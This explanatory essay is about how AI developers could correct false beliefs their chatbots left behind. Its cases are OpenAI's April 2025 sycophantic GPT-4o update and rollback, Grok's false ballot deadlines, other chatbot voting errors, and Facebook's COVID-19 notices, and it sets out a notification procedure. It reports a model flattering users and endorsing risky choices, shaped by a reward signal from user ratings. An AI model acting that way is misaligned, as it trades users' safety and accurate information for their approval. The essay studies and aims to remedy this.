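OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, saved memories and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, reward signals score a model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

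The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release it. User approval was a poor safeguard. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, people also gave the chatbot that misled them better ratings than the one that told them the truth.

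| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short explanation |
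| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

This was a quick response by most standards. But OpenAI says the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and its shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Nobody has published a count of the people who acted on its advice. If one in 10,000 weekly users did, that would be 50,000 people.

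In both posts, OpenAI told the public that the update had been too flattering, that it had restored an earlier version and that it would change how it trains and tests its models. In the longer post, it also admitted that it had failed to announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and had included too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce future updates and list their known limitations.

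Neither post mentions contacting affected users individually or suggests that people recheck advice they received that week. Someone who missed the posts and the news coverage could easily have kept trusting a conversation that OpenAI considered unreliable.

### What the rollback left in place

The rollback left in place what users already believed, what they had decided, and the notes and documents from their earlier chats.

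Suppose the woman on warfarin told ChatGPT on 26 April that she felt fine and was thinking of skipping her next blood test, and ChatGPT praised her for trusting her body. By 30 April, the restored version might answer her question much better, but she has already cancelled the appointment, so she has no reason to ask again. ChatGPT may also have saved a note that she prefers to go without regular tests. If she reopens the old chat, the restored model will read the earlier praise as part of the conversation and may build on it.

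The restored version can also have a milder form of the same fault. Allan Brooks's conversation about his imaginary mathematics came after the rollback, and his lawyers blame GPT-4o. OpenAI had described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That may have been true compared with the update, but a reader could have taken it to mean the problem was over.

Correcting users would have been difficult even if OpenAI had tried. The update agreed with different people about different things, so there was no single false claim for a notice to correct. A general statement that ChatGPT had been too agreeable is much like the notice that failed to reverse the effects of biased autocomplete. The woman could believe that statement completely without connecting it to her blood test. To help her, OpenAI would have had to find her conversation and tell her that skipping the test was a bad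 idea.

### Grok's ballot deadlines

A wrong answer about voting is much easier to identify and correct. On 21 July 2024, President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election. Within hours, people were sharing a false claim from Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. All nine still had time to change the candidates on their ballots.

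Five states' chief election officials complained to X's owner, Elon Musk, in a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. But posts showing the answer had reached millions of people on several platforms, and Grok kept repeating the error for more than a week, until 31 July. The officials asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a website run by election administrators, as ChatGPT already did.

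After the officials' letter, X changed Grok (Fernando, 2024) and began directing people who searched for election terms to Vote.gov, a government website (The Decoder, 2024). The officials did more than anyone to tell the public that the deadlines were wrong, but their letter didn't ask X to contact the people who had already seen them.

X could have found the subscribers who got the answer from Grok, and probably many of the people who liked or shared it on X. It had no way to contact people who saw a screenshot on another platform, and the disclaimer would have been little help to them, since a screenshot can easily leave it out. When a false answer has spread this far, only a public correction can reach some of the people who believe it, so a developer needs to make one as well as contact its own users.

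### Wrong voting answers in 2026

Two years later, sending users to official sources had not solved the problem. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, on tests of seven AI products, including chatbots and Google's AI search features, using questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

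*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites an earlier study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Because that figure includes incomplete answers, the lower October figure doesn't show that the chatbots improved. Journalists also found serious errors when they had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the United States (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships that supplied their chatbots with reliable election information.

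If a million people had asked questions like those in the October sample, about 59,000 would have received an answer that could have misled them about how to vote. The researchers asked the questions themselves, so their results don't identify any misled voters to notify. A published report can show a company what to fix and may alert some of the public, but only the companies could search their records for people who had asked about the same deadlines and tell them the right date.

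They would also have had to do it quickly, because correcting a voter's false belief about a registration deadline is useless once the real deadline has passed.

### Facebook's notices about COVID-19

Social media companies have tried contacting people about falsehoods they had already seen. Facebook rarely did so before the pandemic. The main exception was Russian disinformation, according to Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020). In April 2020, the company announced that it would message people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 posts that it later removed. Rosen (2020) explains in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that the messages would point people to a list of myths debunked by the World Health Organization.

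Facebook didn't tell users which post had been false. It told the UK Parliament that it couldn't show people a fact-check of the post because the post no longer existed. Facebook used a banner in the news feed to urge users to help friends and family avoid false information about COVID-19, and many were confused about what it referred to, according to techyes' *Facebook covid 19 misinformation notifications* (2020). A person who had liked a dozen posts about the virus that month couldn't tell which belief to give up.

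In December 2020, Facebook redesigned the notices to tell people that it had removed a post they had interacted with. The notification, as quoted by Social Media Today, began, "We removed a post you liked that had false, potentially harmful information". People who clicked on it saw a thumbnail of the post, where they had seen it, how they had engaged with it and why it was false. This was much closer to the specific debriefings that have worked in experiments. It also shows that a company can remove a post and still identify it later.

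Facebook published no measurements of what people believed before or after these notices, so it isn't known how well either version worked. Rosen reports that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning label on a post did not go on to view it. That figure measures clicks on labelled posts, so it can't show whether a later notice changed the mind of someone who had already read a post without a label.

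The notices also missed people who had read a post without reacting to it. An AI developer has an advantage here because it can often tell which account received a chatbot's answer, whether or not the user reacted to it.

X sends similar alerts when a post that someone liked, replied to or reposted later receives a Community Note, which is a correction that other users write and rate. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) studied the people who wrote the misleading posts. It found no detectable drop in their misleading posts after a correction. It also found little change in how often they posted after their first correction, whether they had many followers or few. This is weak evidence about whether the alerts change readers' beliefs, because people who wrote the posts had committed themselves to a claim in public,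 and they may accept that one post was wrong and still write other misleading ones.

Facebook's experience also shows that a correction can overstate certainty. In February 2021 it began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped because investigations into the origin of the virus were continuing. Anyone notified about such a post in between would have been told that an open question was settled. A developer should therefore check a correction more carefully than an ordinary answer, and be ready to contact the same people again if the correction turns out to be wrong.

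### How much one notice can achieve

Suppose 10,000 people with no firm opinion ask an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. After a wrong answer, their average belief that it is safe rises from 45 to 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer sends all of them a notice, but only 30% read it. Among those who do, the notice undoes 80% of the rise.

The readers' average falls by 32 points, to 53, and everyone else's stays at 85. The average for the whole group is therefore 0.3 × 53 + 0.7 × 85 = 75.4, a fall of 9.6 points. The notice has removed 24% (0.3 × 0.8) of the original 40-point rise in belief.

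Even a perfectly written notice would remove only 30%, because 70% of people never read it. Doubling readership to 60% with the original wording would remove 48%. A developer should probably spend less time polishing the text and more time getting people to open it. If the effect then halves within a month, as it did for the corrections to false claims described earlier, the original 24% would shrink to 12%.

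The 30% is an assumption, but it isn't obviously too low. Rosen reports that by April 2020 Facebook had directed more than 2 billion people to COVID-19 resources, and that more than 350 million of them, or roughly one in six, had clicked through. Those prompts were general and went to people whether or not they had been misled, so a larger share might click through from a notice about their own conversation.

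Average belief also doesn't show how much danger each person is in. Suppose 5% of the people who got the wrong answer account for half of the expected harm, because they take warfarin every day and have ibuprofen in the house. Suppose also that reading the notice reduces belief by 80%, and that harm falls in proportion. If the developer gets 80% of the high-risk group and 30% of everyone else to read the notice, it prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 44%, of the remaining harm. That is nearly double the 24% it would prevent if only 30% of each group read it.

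### What incident plans and laws ask for

Two years before the rollback, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted methods from cybersecurity to AI models found after release to pose catastrophic risks. Developers could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its features, forbid some uses or shut it down. They could also return to an earlier model, as OpenAI did.

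The plan has four stages. Developers prepare by deciding what would trigger a response and who has authority to order it. They monitor the model through tests, user reports and news coverage. When something goes wrong, they contain the damage and fix its cause. Afterwards they restore the service, notify customers and review what happened.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend warning customers in order of importance, starting with those whose safety depends on the model, such as the makers of mental health apps. For individual subscribers, they think a public announcement, an email and an update on the website may be enough. These notices explain the problem and the options for replacing the service, but they don't correct what the model has already told people.

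This gap is understandable in a framework about catastrophes. One of its examples is a user who gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, and the developer can only prevent further cases. When a model has instilled a false belief, a message sent the next day can still stop someone from acting on it, but an incident plan that ends when the model is fixed leaves out that message.

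O'Brien and colleagues also point out that some harms build up without any clear incident, and they are unsure whether their tools would help with those. Sycophancy can cause this kind of harm. One user hearing that a doubtful plan is brilliant is unlikely to attract attention, even if the same thing is happening to thousands of others.

Incident-reporting laws also focus on physical and catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. A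 false belief isn't an incident under either law. If the woman on warfarin bled badly after taking ibuprofen, her case might meet the European definition, but the report would go to officials, not to other users who had received the same answer.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, it was legally unclear in 2023 what developers had to tell their customers. They suggest American rules on recall notices as a guide, in case the law treats an AI model as a consumer product. Recalls are a useful comparison because they deal with dangerous products that are already in people's homes, which stopping production won't remove.

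Consumer protection law might apply to some cases. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024) investigated Facebook's owner, Meta, under a law against deceptive business practices, which covers misleading omissions. It found that Meta had publicised how much COVID-19 misinformation it removed without warning users about the harm of engaging with what remained, although Meta's own studies had linked such content to vaccine refusal. The office argued that the announcements had reassured people they could trust what they saw. A developer could create a similar false impression by announcing a rollback without warning users, when it knows that many of them are still acting on the old model's advice.

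But the investigation was about whether Meta had been open with its customers, and it didn't establish a duty to correct their beliefs. It was also too slow for users who need a correction within a week. The office demanded documents in June 2021, spent almost two years in court to get some of them, and published its findings in October 2024.

### Finding the people who saw the error

No settled procedure exists for correcting users' beliefs, so a developer has to work one out from the evidence on corrections and from what companies have tried. Suppose a developer discovers that one model version, in use for five days, sometimes told people that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. The developer has already withdrawn that version and confirmed the correct advice with a pharmacist.

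Next, the developer has to find the conversations. A simple search finds 20,000 that mention both drugs, and a model reads them and marks 12,000 as containing the false claim. Reviewers can then check a sample of its decisions. If 450 out of 500 marked conversations contain the claim, the true number among the 12,000 is about 10,800. If 10 out of 500 unmarked ones also contain it, the model has missed about 160 of the other 8,000. That is good coverage, but about 1,200 people would receive a notice about something the assistant never told them. The developer can reduce this number by sending a notice only when the model can quote the false sentence.

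This search is much harder for sycophancy because the conversations share no common phrase. The developer could start with classifiers like those that flagged ChatGPT's agreement with Brooks, and look for chats in which the assistant strongly endorsed a plan involving medicine, money, the law or a break with family. A second model could then judge whether the endorsement was reasonable.

The developer won't find everyone. Some users will have deleted their chats, and others will have used another company's app built on the same model. That company may be the only one that knows who those users are, so the developer has to send it the correction and ask it to do its own search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest settling matters like this in contracts before anything goes wrong. If people have downloaded the model and run it themselves, there may be no records to search.

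Searching private conversations about health intrudes on users' privacy. That is easier to justify for a serious drug interaction than for a wrong film date. The developer could limit the intrusion by running the search automatically inside each account and showing the user any correction it finds, without giving staff a list of people who take warfarin. Reviewers would still need some conversations to check accuracy, but they could work from a small sample with names removed. The developer should also delete the results when the work is finished and never use them for advertising.

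### Deciding whom to reach first

The developer can rank people by how badly they could be hurt, how likely they are to act on the answer, and how much time is left to prevent the harm. The conversations often contain this information.

| What the conversation shows | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The user takes warfarin and plans to take ibuprofen | A message in the app that the user must acknowledge, plus an email, within hours |
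| The user asked for a relative who takes warfarin | The same, with a request to tell the relative today |
| The user takes neither drug and was writing an essay | A correction in the original chat |

If a model gave users a wrong voting deadline, the developer should contact them in a different order. It should start with people in states where the real deadline is closest, even if the possible harm is the same everywhere.

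### Sending the correction

The correction belongs in the original chat, next to the false answer. The user can then see what it refers to, and it will be in the model's context if the conversation continues. But many people never return to an old chat, so those at serious risk also need a notification or an email. Other people may see these on a shared screen, so the subject line "A correction to an answer you received on 26 April" is more private than one that mentions warfarin.

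The message to the woman can use much the same wording as the assistant's own correction in the earlier example, with two additions: "Keep taking your warfarin as prescribed unless your doctor or clinic tells you otherwise. If you passed this advice on to anyone, please tell them too." If the false answer had explained a symptom, the message should also give the true explanation. The message can come from the assistant, which might preserve more of her trust, as long as it makes clear that the company has checked the correction.

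The notice includes the line about continuing warfarin because an alarming message can cause new harm. Someone who reads only that she received dangerous advice about her blood thinner might stop taking it, which could lead to a clot. Every urgent notice should say what to do and what not to change. The developer also needs staff who can answer replies, so that a person who has just learned an assistant put her in danger doesn't get the kind of generic responses Brooks received.

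In the same step, the developer should correct saved notes and any lists or plans that it still stores.

### Reminders without needless alarm

A week later, the developer can write again to everyone in the most serious group. People who haven't opened the first notice should get the full correction through a different channel. Those who have read it need only a short reminder. If someone still remembers the correction, the developer can wait to raise it again until that person next asks the assistant about pain.

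A clear correction seems unlikely to strengthen a false belief, even in people who had never heard it, though Facebook was concerned about exposing people to misinformation again. But users who get a notice about every wrong film date may stop opening the developer's messages and miss the one about bleeding. The developer can correct minor errors later, in the original chat.

The same reasoning counts against sending the ibuprofen notice to all users. Most don't take warfarin, some would worry for no reason, and many would learn to ignore such messages. A public statement would still help people like the woman's brother, who heard the false advice without using the assistant, and users the search missed.

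### Measuring what was undone

Opening a notice doesn't prove that a user's belief has changed, so the developer should survey a random sample of everyone who received the false answer, whether or not they opened the correction. In the earlier example, surveying only readers would show an 80% drop in the added belief, when the drop across the whole group was 24%. People who ignore notices may also ignore surveys, so the developer should compare the response rates of readers and non-readers and adjust the average for any difference.

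The developer also needs a comparison group to measure a correction's effect, because users may learn the truth from a pharmacist or forget the false claim. The usual experiment would withhold the correction from a random half of users. That would be indefensible if the error could cause bleeding, but acceptable for a harmless mistake, such as a wrong date for a historical event, if the developer sent those users the correction a week later. For dangerous errors, the developer can correct everyone at once and randomly vary the wording or the form of the reminder. This shows which version works better, but not how much more effective either is than sending no correction.

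A rollback also lets the developer compare the people it misled with those who asked about ibuprofen and warfarin just after it restored the old version and got the right answer. This second group is a reasonable stand-in for C, the group that heard only the truth. If their average belief that the combination is safe is 12, and the average among everyone who got the false answer is still 75.4 after the notice, the residual influence is about 63 points. The two groups may differ slightly, for example if news of the error led more worried people to ask, so the developer should compare their ages, health and earlier questions if it can do so without collecting more private information.

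The survey should also cover whether people have taken ibuprofen since the notice, called a clinic or told anyone else about the mistake. Anyone who still thinks the combination is safe should get the correction again as soon as they submit their answers.
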